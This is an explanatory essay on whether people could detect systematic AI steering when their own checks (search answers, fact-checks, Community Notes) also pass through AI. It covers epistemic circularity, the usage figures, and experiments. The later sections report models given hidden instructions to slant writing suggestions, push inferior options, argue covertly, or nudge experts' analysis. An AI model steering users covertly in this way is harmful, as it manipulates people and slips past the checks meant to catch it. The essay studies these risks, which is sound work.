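# Could societies notice systematic steering when their means of checking also pass through AI?

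## When does checking become circular?

People usually find out that a source has misled them by comparing it with another, as when a reader buys a second newspaper or a reporter checks the court record. This works as long as the second source did not get its content or errors from the first. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help many people read, write, search and check facts, so the same bias could in principle affect both a text and everything a reader might use to check it. Whether a society could still notice the bias is partly a question about AI and partly an older one in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge.

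Suppose a reader suspects that an AI summary of a housing bill is one-sided. She searches the web, and an AI answer at the top of the page gives much the same account. She asks a friend who follows housing policy, and the friend agrees, in a message that an AI assistant drafted from a few words. Then she finds a fact-check whose writer used an AI tool to gather and condense the evidence. If these accounts agree because each is based independently on the text of the bill, she has good reason to drop her doubt. But if they agree because they all came from one model, or from several models with the same habits, their agreement gives her no further evidence, and she can't tell from her position which of these happened.

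What reaches a reader is *AI-mediated* if an AI system wrote, edited, summarised, translated, ranked or selected it on its way from one person to another. A *slant* is a consistent lean in an AI system's output. It can come from false claims or from selection, omission and emphasis, so a summary can be slanted even if every sentence in it is true. *Steering* is a consistent, deliberate push by a person, an organisation or an AI system on what many people read, write or believe. *Drift* is a change in one direction across a whole population, intended or not.

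A company that instructs its chatbot to play down rent control is steering. A chatbot can also pick up the same slant from its training text without anyone choosing it. In both cases, opinion has drifted if users gradually come to think worse of rent control, and an early observer would see the same pattern of answers leaning one way and opinion then following.

Three ordinary checks might catch systematic steering. The first is comparing notes, which reveals only the differences between people's information. Wittgenstein's example of how this fails, as Hauptli notes in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, is buying several copies of the same newspaper to confirm a headline. The second is fact-checking, which compares a claim with the evidence. It works better on false statements than on omissions, because an omission leaves no sentence to check.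 The third is an audit, in which outsiders test an AI service systematically by asking it questions or recording what real users see. An audit can reveal a pattern across thousands of answers that no single reader would see.

What a check requires also depends on whether it is meant to notice a change, measure it or find its cause. Teachers may sense that student essays have begun to lean one way. To measure the change, they need a reference point, which is a record, sample or measurement that the suspected slant could not have affected, such as essays from ten years ago. To find the cause, someone has to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in those ten years, and then separate steering from accident, which may require access to a company's instructions and training records. A society could notice a change without ever finding its cause. Circularity can undermine any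 of these stages. For example, if an analyst has a model score the old and new essays for lean, the results will reflect whatever lean the model has.

### Where the worry arose

Early research on AI-mediated communication studied fairly simple tools such as suggested replies, machine translation and writing assistants. *Filter Babel* (Sarkar, 2026) cites findings that suggested replies change how people interact and perceive one another, and that writing with an opinionated model shifts the writer's own views. Sarkar adds that a conflict of interest may arise if one system both generates a person's media and trains that person to evaluate media. Sarkar does not predict that this will happen, and points out that an AI tutor could make people harder to mislead by showing them conflicting evidence.

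Hendrix (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk*, interviewed the media scholar John Wihbey, who asked what happens when AI changes journalism, social media and opinion polling all at once. Wihbey described a loop in which AI conditions people to believe something, they talk and behave accordingly, and their behaviour feeds back into the model. Polls are one of the usual ways to detect a shift in opinion, so AI's effect on polling could make such a shift harder to notice.

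Daniel Kokotajlo made a more general argument in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, written when GPT-3 was still new. Kokotajlo noted that AI can refine persuasion using data from millions of conversations, with much faster feedback than earlier propagandists had. People's defences improve too, but Kokotajlo expected persuasion to gain somewhat more, making collective reasoning worse. A society that reasons worse is worse at noticing and solving problems in general, including problems with AI and the decline in its own reasoning.

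Kokotajlo labelled all this speculation. He expected a gradual decline rather than a massive one, and gave 5% credence to the idea that the problem might matter more than AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He thought it possible but improbable that truth would rise to the top once every side of a debate had powerful tools for making arguments, because two decades of the internet had not worked out that way. He offered no measurement to support that impression, so the essay is more useful as an account of how a society might lose its ability to notice steering than as evidence that one has.

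Kokotajlo's argument is about how well people reason. Circular checking would remain a problem for people who reasoned perfectly.

### Epistemic circularity

Epistemic circularity means relying on a source to establish that the same source is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts that the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared this to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him. His answer doesn't settle the question, because a dishonest man would also say yes.

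This difficulty, known as the "problem of the criterion", goes back to the ancient Pyrrhonian sceptics. It comes from two claims that both seem reasonable. The first is that you can know something from a source only if you already know the source is reliable. The second is that you can know a source is reliable only if you already know that some of its claims are true. If both are right, you have nowhere to start. You can use a second source to check the first only if you have already checked the second, and because sources are limited, you eventually return to one you have already used, as the reader of the housing bill may have done in an afternoon.

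Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, examined this problem for sense perception. Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. You can check by looking, but then you are using perception to check perception. You can ask someone else to look, but Alston remarks that this "hardly changes the logic of the situation". You can set up a camera, but somebody will have to look at the photographs. None of these arguments includes the premise that perception is reliable, so they avoid the crude circularity of using the conclusion as a premise. Their reliance on perception becomes apparent only when someone keeps asking why anybody should accept the premises.

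Alston calls a source *basic* if any otherwise cogent argument for its reliability has to use premises drawn from that source. Perception, memory and reasoning plausibly qualify. An AI system does not, at least while there is a printed copy of the bill, a witness to the debate, or an archive that no model has touched. The reader's problem therefore differs from the sceptic's, because it depends on how information happens to reach her and could get better or worse. Her checking becomes circular when everything it draws on has passed through the systems she doubts. Reading the bill herself would not be circular in this way, because she would still be relying on her eyes and memory, but she does not doubt those.

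Philosophers usually answer the problem of the criterion by giving up one of the two claims. Many accept that people can gain knowledge from a source before they know anything about its reliability. According to the "bootstrapping" objection, this makes knowledge too easy to get. Jonathan Vogel gave the standard example in 2000. Roxanne's car has an accurate fuel gauge, but she doesn't know that. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and so that the gauge was right this time. After many days of this, she has counted no errors and infers that the gauge is reliable. If a belief is justified whenever a reliable process produced it, each of her steps is justified, even though she never checked the tank.

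Stewart Cohen pressed the same objection against a much wider range of theories. In the version in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (Cohen 2010), a man tests his colour vision by having someone hold up coloured cards. The first card looks red, so he concludes that it is red and that he saw it correctly. The test would have gone just as smoothly if his eyes had made every red thing look green. Cohen does allow the test a little value. If the colours had seemed to flicker, the man would have had a sign of trouble, so a smooth run is some evidence against an erratic fault, though it has no bearing on a systematic one.

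The same split appears in a puzzle that Barnett (2013) uses in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*. An island is home to knights, who answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves, who answer every one incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. A visitor named Raymond asks an islander whether he is a knight, and the islander says yes. All knights and knaves would say yes, as would half the fools. If Raymond began by thinking the three types equally likely, the probability that the islander is a knight rises from 33% to 40%, and the probability that he is a knave rises by the same amount. The answer gives Raymond a little evidence that the islander isn't a fool, but doesn't help him tell a knight from a knave.

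A slant is consistent by definition, like the knave's answers. Several techniques have an AI system verify its own work, such as by sampling many answers and keeping the most common one, or by having copies of a model debate. Like Cohen's card test, these techniques help against errors that vary from one answer to the next. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that they show promising results but cannot detect errors the model makes consistently.

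Barnett also argues that it is a mistake to trust a questionable source on any matter without prior reason to think it reliable, and that trusting what it says about itself is just a special case. On this view, a reader who asks a chatbot about housing is on no safer ground than one who asks it "are you biased?" Long use doesn't help either. Cohen discusses an example of Jonathan Weisberg's in which Starla, who already knows that the *Times* is reliable, reads its first sentence, takes it as true, and becomes slightly more confident about the next one. Even that small gain is unjustified, because she has learned only what the first sentence was.

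### Why a circle does not show that the source is wrong

In Vogel's example, Roxanne's gauge is accurate, but her procedure for checking it is still worthless. That flaw in the check tells us nothing about the fuel. Similarly, someone who discovers that all her confirmations of a summary came through one AI model is back to whatever suspicion she had before she started, because the discovery doesn't show that the summary is slanted.

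Alston argued that a circular argument can even justify belief in a source's reliability, provided the source is in fact reliable and people do not need to establish that beforehand. But in later work quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he remarked that one could say the same of crystal-ball gazing: if it is reliable, its own record will show that it is. People ask about reliability to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, and an argument that can be made for both cannot do that. The argument is weakest for someone who already has a reason to doubt the source, because that doubt extends to the beliefs the argument relies on.

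What exactly goes wrong in such arguments is still disputed. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) presents the other side's question: if a method really is legitimate, why shouldn't one use it to certify itself? We can judge a practical check without answering that, using a more modest principle from Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me*: "If an investigation can't undermine a conclusion, it can't support it either."

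Titelbaum illustrates circular checking with a king who has heard, from an unreliable source, that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell the court about his conquests. If the rumour is true, the jester must tell true stories, and if it is false, he must invent convincing ones, on pain of death. The stories the king hears happen to be true, but he could have predicted the performance either way, so they give him no more reason to believe the rumour than he had before. Titelbaum calls this a "no-lose investigation" because the inquirer knows in advance that it might support the conclusion and cannot count against it. He argues that no correct theory of justification allows such an investigation, setting aside some odd cases, such as those involving memory loss.

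### The test in probabilities

Real checks usually work better than the king's. They catch some slanted texts and miss others, so the principle has to allow for degrees. In terms of probability, passing a check is evidence that a text is clean only if slanted texts pass less often than clean ones. We can calculate how strong that evidence is with Bayes' rule.

P(slant | pass) = P(slant) × P(pass | slant) ÷ [P(slant) × P(pass | slant) + P(clean) × P(pass | clean)]

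Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 summaries are slanted, and that a check passes 95% of the 900 clean ones, or 855. If the check passes 20% of the slanted summaries, then 20 of the 875 that pass are slanted, so the chance that a summary is slanted falls from 10% before the check to about 2.3% after it passes. If the check passes 80% of the slanted summaries, the chance falls only to about 8.6% (80 of 935). If it passes 95% of them, the same rate as for clean summaries, the chance stays at 10% (95 of 950).

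| Slanted texts that pass | Chance of slant after a pass | Chance of slant after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 95% | 10% | 10% |

Titelbaum's principle concerns the right-hand column. A check can reassure only to the extent that a failure would have been alarming. In the bottom row, the check fails 50 texts in every thousand, so it looks from outside like a working filter, but the failures carry no information about slant.

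The middle row probably deserves the most attention, because a partly compromised check is easy to overrate. A pass from such a check lowers the chance of slant only a little. It would take about nine passes to reach the 2.3% that one good check delivers, assuming the nine checks miss different texts. Checks built on similar models may tend to miss the same ones, and then the later passes add very little. A check can also be worse than the one in the bottom row, if it shares a slant so strongly that it flags clean text. If it passes 95% of slanted summaries and only 80% of clean ones, a pass should raise the reader's estimate of the chance of slant slightly, from 10% to nearly 12%.

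These numbers also bear on a stronger claim about AI checking AI. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) considers a model that produces a claim and hands it to a second model, which the surrounding software treats as an expert tool. The software accepts the second model's verdict as an observation, like an instrument reading, and uses it to decide whether the claim stands. The paper offers a proof sketch that this is circular justification, because one generated statement certifies another of the same kind, and adds that a stronger second model does not fix the problem. This seems right as a point about labels, since calling a model a tool does not turn its output into a measurement. But the verdict can still be useful evidence. A reader learns much more from a second model that passes 20% of slanted texts than from one that passes 80%, whatever the software calls it.

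A tester who wants to learn how often a check misses slanted text has to run it on texts whose slant is already known, perhaps because people wrote it in deliberately, and count the misses. If the suspect model also decides which test texts count as slanted, the resulting rate is as circular as Roxanne's record of her gauge, which relied on the gauge's own readings. Even a properly made test will probably make the check look better than it is, because testers can only plant slants they thought of.

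## How much reading, writing and checking already passes through AI?

A claim about the housing bill might begin in a senator's press release, pass through a local newspaper, and reach the reader as a search answer or as a post with a correction underneath. AI can play a part at each of these steps, and there are published figures for most of them. Some figures measure *use*, meaning that a person or organisation employs an AI tool for some task. Others measure *exposure*, meaning that AI output reaches people. *Reliance*, meaning that people accept AI output without consulting anything else, matters most for circular checking, but there is the least evidence about it.

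### Press releases and official documents

Press releases from members of the US Congress give a rough indication of how quickly sources have taken up AI. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) tracks how often these releases use the em-dash, which is common in AI prose. The share with at least one em-dash in running text rose from about 13% to 24.8% in 2025, after four years of little change. Among 262 offices with at least ten releases from each period, about three quarters used em-dashes more densely than before, so a few offices can't account for the rise. AI drafting would explain it, but staff also turned over after the 2024 election, and new press secretaries may punctuate differently.

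In *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, Liang (2026) used vocabulary to estimate the share of AI-assisted text in large collections, and found it in corporate and United Nations press releases, job postings and consumer complaints. Liang first tested the method on mixtures of human and AI text in known proportions, and the error for corporate releases stayed below 3.3%. By the end of 2025, almost 90% of biomedical papers showed signs of AI-assisted writing, according to *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026).

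Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, looked for AI text in government publications. They collected 3,068 documents from ten sources and compared those from 2024, 2025 and early 2026 with a baseline from 2021, before chatbots were widely used. The four American sources were the army journal *Military Review*, news from the defence research agency DARPA, releases from the White House science office, and AI-related documents in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The six Chinese sources were the internet regulator, the science ministry, commentary in the army's newspaper, and three sets of AI-related policy documents from the central government's website.

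Pangram, a commercial AI detector, split every document into passages, classified each one, and reported what fraction of the text looked AI-generated. In 2021 that fraction was close to zero for every source. By 2026 it averaged about 5% for the American sources and 7% for the Chinese ones, and four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal.

| Source | Documents from 2026 | Average share of text flagged as AI | 95% interval |
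|---|---|---|---|
| All four US sources | 139 | 5% | 1–11% |
| *Military Review* | 35 | 10% | 4–17% |
| DARPA news | 13 | 8% | 0–20% |
| All six Chinese sources | 426 | 7% | 2–12% |
| Internet regulator | 100 | 13% | 7–19% |
| Science ministry | 42 | 11% | 2–21% |

The intervals for the two countries overlap almost entirely, so the pilot gives no reason to think one government uses AI more than the other. The types of documents and institutions where AI text appeared may be more informative. In the American sample, it was mostly in essays on military doctrine and write-ups of finished research. Pangram found none in the Federal Register documents or the White House releases (though only five of those dated from 2026). In the Chinese sample, two of the highest scores belonged to bodies that write or administer technology policy.

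Pangram is an AI product, and its maker helped to fund the study. Atkinson and O'Bryan also had a Claude model spot-check 200 documents for collection errors, and used language models for some of their code and prose. The 2021 documents make this reliance on AI less of a problem, because a detector prone to false alarms would have flagged some of them. But they don't show how much AI text Pangram misses. Paraphrasing can hide AI text from a detector, and there has been little independent testing of Pangram on Chinese. An official who has a chatbot summarise a file and then writes the memo by hand leaves no AI text to detect. AI's real part in these documents is therefore probably larger than 5% or 7%.

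### Newsrooms and the open web

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1% as wholly or partly AI-generated. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It was 31% for articles in languages other than English, most of which were in Spanish. Weather reports had the highest share, and stories about war and crime had some of the lowest.

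Some of the co-authors work for Pangram. As a cross-check, the team ran a rival detector, GPTZero, on 500 flagged and 500 unflagged articles. Its results agreed with Pangram's on 98.4% of the unflagged articles but only 78.4% of the flagged ones. The two products may treat partly human articles differently, so the true share might be somewhat lower. Readers would seldom know that AI had been used, since only seven of 200 flagged articles that the team checked by hand disclosed it.

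Pangram flagged 0.7% of news articles but 4.5% of opinion pieces at the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*. Many of the flagged pieces were by senators, chief executives and other prominent guests. In a Semafor analysis of 310 guest columns that the three papers ran in about a month, quoted in beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026), Pangram labelled ten as at least 80% AI and another 40 as partly AI. AI text seems to reach these papers mainly through outside contributors, much as it does through press releases.

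AI writing is much more common on the open web. The company Graphite sampled 55,400 English-language articles from a public web archive, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that about half of new articles have been primarily AI-generated since early 2025, with no clear rise since. This measures what people publish, and AI-generated articles could be a much smaller share of what people read.

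### Search answers and chatbots

Surveys of readers come closer to measuring exposure. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* found that 54% of people across six countries had seen an AI-generated answer to one of their searches in the past week. Of those who saw such answers, a third said they consistently clicked through to the sources and 28% said they rarely or never did. Half trusted the answers. The click figures are some evidence about reliance, but people don't always report their habits accurately, and many said they verify answers about health and politics elsewhere.

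Google mostly keeps its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, out of searches for breaking news and shows links to original reporting instead. But the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) notes that the summaries appear for background questions about the same events. Someone who searched for last night's vote on the housing bill would probably get news stories, but could well get an AI summary if they asked what rent control does to rents.

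Far fewer people go to a chatbot for news. Across the 48 countries and territories in the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 10% did so each week, up from 7% in 2025. The figure was 14% in South Korea and 4% in the UK, the lowest in the survey. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. People who get news from chatbots also tend to follow the news closely through many outlets, so most of them have many other sources to compare an answer with.

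Companies' own totals are much larger, but they count every kind of use. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) classified 4.30 million publicly available chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them. People mostly wanted information, a draft, or help with a document, and only a small minority stated an opinion. These conversations are not a representative sample of AI use, but a few per cent of 1.2 billion users would still be tens of millions of people using AI for political matters, such as asking what a law says.

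Among people who use chatbots for news, 33% ask them to assess how reliable a news source is, or about 3% of everyone surveyed. This use ranks highly in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. Readers there may have more reason than most to want a second opinion, and fewer good places to get one. Asking a chatbot about a newspaper comes close to circular checking, and becomes circular if the article or the chatbot's grounds for judging the paper came from the same model. Some people also check the chatbot against its sources. Of those who use chatbots for news, 42% say they always or often click through to the original story, and they give verification as a reason more often than search users do.

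### Fact-checkers and Community Notes

Professional fact-checkers have adopted AI quickly. The International Fact-Checking Network surveyed its members in February 2026, and 141 organisations in 71 countries answered. In Poynter's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 53.3% said they had integrated AI into their work, and another 27.7% had tested it without adopting it. The share that used no AI was 5.1%, down from 20% a year earlier. The most common use was research and information gathering (77.4%), followed by translation (55.5%), while 30.7% used AI for writing or editing. Forty per cent said they tell readers when AI played a significant part in a fact-check.

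These figures count organisations that use AI, however much or little they use it. One that once had a chatbot find a phone number could be counted the same as one that has it gather the evidence for every verdict. Still, a slant would be hardest to detect afterwards at the research stage, because it would work by omission. Most organisations (73%) expect AI to keep a supporting role over the next three years, and only 5.8% expect it to lead. Financial pressure may lead them to rely on it more than they intend, since 38.3% cut staff in 2025 and about three quarters described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis.

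AI has taken over far more of the work in Community Notes, the system of crowd-written corrections on the social network X. Volunteers propose short notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems run by outside developers or by X itself have also been able to propose notes. Human ratings still determine which notes appear.

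R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all Community Notes between September 2025 and March 2026, and that 18% of those AI notes reached "Helpful" status, more than double the human rate. AI's share of the notes that readers see therefore grew much faster than its share of the notes written. The news site Indicator put AI's share of visible notes at about 11% in December and 18% in early January. It also found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May.

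Indicator described those contributors as anonymous bots run by hobbyists and researchers, but *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that X itself now runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team, reports that the team's system, the Community Writer, produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of Helpful ones in June 2026. Among posts that carried a Helpful note, 42% had no note proposed by a human and 30% had none proposed by an AI.

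Miller and colleagues read the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI's note, liked it, and felt no need to write another. It could also mean that volunteers are gradually leaving. Indicator has reported research in which requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after X launched its chatbot, Grok. A separate study also found fewer proposed notes but could not show that Grok was the cause. X's totals show that the daily number of Helpful notes rose 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, so there are now 186 for every 100 before. If the Community Writer's June share still held, it wrote about 97 of those 186 and everyone else wrote about 89. By this rough estimate, most of the AI's notes would be additional, and other writers would be producing modestly fewer than before.

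The Community Writer drafts its notes with two Grok models, and another customised Grok model helps to decide which drafts to submit. X users often reply to a doubtful post by asking Grok whether it is true, and those questions help to determine which posts the note-writing systems receive. So a reader who asks Grok about a post and later finds a note that agrees may have consulted closely related models twice. Raters assess the note in between, and their agreement is real evidence if they open the linked sources, but weaker evidence if they also ask Grok. They cannot rate a note that no one wrote, so they would miss a slant in which posts the system leaves alone unless a human wrote the missing notes.

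### What still bypasses AI

A tenant knows what happened to her own rent without any AI, and her neighbours can tell her about theirs. Such knowledge is hard to steer, but nobody can judge a housing law's effect on a whole country from a few neighbours' rents. Conversation also bypasses AI only when the other person's information didn't come through AI.

The housing bill remains a good check on a summary of it, even if a legislator's aide drafted the bill with AI, because the question is what the bill says. But if AI helped write a press release about the bill's effects, quoting the release accurately passes on any slant it had.

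Reporters at the scene, and the people they interview, bring in facts that no model had beforehand. Much of the public still gets reporters' work fairly directly. In the 2026 Digital News Report, 52% of respondents watch television news and 51% use news organisations' own sites and apps, though both figures have fallen by 12 or 13 points since 2020. Print is declining faster among young people. Of the 18-to-24-year-olds who had not read a newspaper in the past week, 56% had never read one regularly. Social media and video networks are now the most widely used source, at 54%, and 12% of people get news nowhere else. Software ranks most of what people see there, so even a bystander's video may be AI-mediated.

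No domain depends fully on AI yet, but some are much closer than others. News of events is furthest from full dependence, at least at large outlets and in English; small papers and Spanish-language coverage in the United States are closer. In biomedicine, AI has touched the wording of nearly every new paper, but laboratories can still repeat the experiments. Background questions about policy are probably more exposed than either, because AI answers are common there and many people don't make the effort to use the original. The survey doesn't show how dependent professional fact-checking is, since nearly everyone uses AI and no one has measured how many verdicts would change without it. Corrections on X are the closest to full dependence. One company's system writes about half of those that readers see, and volunteers' ratings are the main thing keeping the process from being AI checking AI.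 X publishes the notes and ratings, which allowed outsiders to count the AI's share.

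## Would people notice a slant by themselves or by comparing notes?

Readers would depend less on volunteers and fact-checkers if they could tell when an AI system was slanted. Researchers have tested whether people can by giving them a system with a known slant and asking what they thought of it.

### Biased suggestions and biased advice

Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested slanted suggestions from autocomplete, which proposes the rest of a sentence as someone types. In two preregistered experiments, 2,582 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal or whether felons should be allowed to vote. Some wrote unaided, while others got suggestions from a model that the researchers had told to favour one side. A person who typed "In my view" might see the sentence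 completed with a claim that the death penalty violates the US Constitution.

Participants then rated their position from 1 (no) to 5 (yes). Those who had used the biased tool ended up almost half a point closer to its side than those who had written unaided, as Science News reports in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted toward its side. Similar suggestions had less effect as static text, so the act of writing with them seems to matter too. The survey came straight after the writing, so it can't show how long the change lasted.

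The team asked people about the suggestions to find out whether they had noticed the slant. About three quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most did not realise that the tool had influenced them. The question measures awareness only roughly, because someone who already opposed the death penalty could see which side the tool was on and still find its argument reasonable. About a quarter did not call the suggestions balanced, which would be a great many people if the tool had millions of users. But their doubts would be evidence of a slant only if fewer people had the same doubts about an even-handed tool.

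Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people AI advisers for everyday financial and emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. One adviser was neutral. The other two had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, and one of them also used established influence tactics. The hidden instruction shifted preferences towards the inferior option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones.

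Most people called the misaligned advisers helpful. In the financial scenarios, however, 13.2% and 21.1% did not call the two misaligned advisers helpful, compared with only 2.5% for the neutral one. Anyone with all three sets of ratings would have seen that something was wrong, even though most users had no complaint. In practice, the company running the service would usually hold those ratings. They were a less dependable signal in the emotional scenarios, where 86.5% called one of the misaligned advisers helpful, almost the same as the 87.2% for the neutral one.

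Talking to a slanted model can even increase people's trust in AI. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. People who talked to the model promoting the conspiracy found it more informative and collaborative than the others found the debunking one, and reported greater trust in AI. A later correction reversed the effect on their beliefs, so noticing a slant late can still help.

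*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial in which expertise did not help much. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, used an AI coding agent to analyse data and recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand an advisory service. The analysis included four decisions with two defensible options each. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The specialists chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent also favoured one final recommendation, but this had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

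Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. They had some reason to value its help, since 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws, against 6% of those done with it, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). Neither experience nor low trust in AI reliably protected people from the agent's slant. Because both options were defensible, colleagues could not point to following the agent as a mistake.

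### Why warnings work in some settings and fail in others

Williams-Ceci's team told some participants about the tool's bias before they wrote, and others afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes. In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Williams-Ceci explains that this surprised the researchers because similar warnings had helped people resist misinformation in earlier work.

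Warnings have worked better when a chatbot argues openly. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans each discuss one of their economic misconceptions with ChatGPT. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced the model's persuasive effect by 28%, and participants argued back more. In an experiment with 1,500 people, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade made it less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a benefit from brief instruction about AI.

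The difference may be that a person in an argument knows whose claims to resist, while someone using autocomplete is forming her own view, partly from the tool's words. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher on the autocomplete project, said of an earlier version of the experiment that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded" (AIhub, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, 2023).

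Even a warning that works is a poor substitute for noticing a slant, because somebody has to detect the slant before they can warn anyone about it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT was correcting false beliefs, so the warning made people more resistant to accurate information. It lowered their trust without helping them tell a slanted answer from a sound one.

### Edits that change the meaning

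An author who gives a finished draft to an AI system has a better chance of noticing a slant than someone using autocomplete, because she can compare the result with what she wrote. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) measures how large language models (LLMs) change such drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students each wrote an essay for or against self-driving cars, received comments from a human expert, and revised it. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with instructions that ranged from improving the whole essay to correcting only its grammar.

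They then converted every version into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The students' own revisions moved their essays slightly, in many different directions. The models' revisions moved the essays much further and mostly in the same direction, into a region where none of the human essays lay. This happened with all three models, even when they were told to fix only the grammar.

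One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Asked for a grammar edit, Anthropic's Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. Another student weighed both sides before supporting the cars. Asked for a general revision, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini cut the student's remark that both sides had valid points and called further investment the responsible course.

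Some of the common shift may reflect the models' shared style rather than a political slant, because embeddings respond to style as well as to claims, and the models also roughly doubled the amount of both positive and negative emotional language. But the examples show that a request for light editing can change what an author is committed to. If she reread the two versions side by side, she would probably notice the missing "perhaps", but she could not see that the edits to 85 other essays had gone the same way.

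Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 to a group that could use an AI model as they liked and 45 to a group that could not use one. Of the 55, 28 generated less than 40% of their text with the model, including some who refused to generate any, and the other 27 were heavy users. Essays that took no side were nearly 70% more common among heavy users. But participants chose how much to use the model, so heavy use was not randomly assigned. People with no strong view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let a model write for them, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 with the 45 would avoid this problem, but it would measure the effect of access to AI rather than of heavy use.

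The heavy users were more likely to say that their essay was less creative and not in their own voice. But a writer can feel that an essay doesn't sound like her without realising that its conclusion has moved to the middle.

The third part of the study looked at peer reviews at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. An earlier analysis had estimated that AI wrote or heavily edited 21% of them. Those reviews gave less weight to a paper's clarity and significance and more to things like reproducibility, and their scores averaged one point higher. Reviewers who use AI may be more lenient to begin with, so the models may not account for the whole difference. If they did, AI would have raised the conference's average score by about 0.2 points.

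An author who got one generous review and three less favorable ones would have had no reason to suspect AI, since reviewers often disagree. Abdulhai and colleagues could detect the higher scores in AI-written reviews because people still wrote roughly four fifths of the reviews. If every reviewer had used AI, all the scores might have risen together, leaving no gap between AI and human reviews to find.

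### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most of these experiments measured people soon after they had spent time on a topic the researchers chose. In ordinary chatbot use, the topic has to come up first. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under those conditions in a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject arose naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

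Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no policy question, the shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an argument.

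These results concern attitudes, so they don't show whether participants noticed what the chatbot was doing. People may have recognised the arguments as one-sided and discounted them, or they may have noticed nothing because they saw so few. The second explanation is plausible. If politics came up as often as in the conversations Zu classified, someone who started 100 conversations in eight weeks would have about four on politics, and perhaps none on the policy in question. Such limited exposure would explain the small effect even if people are not good at spotting a slant.

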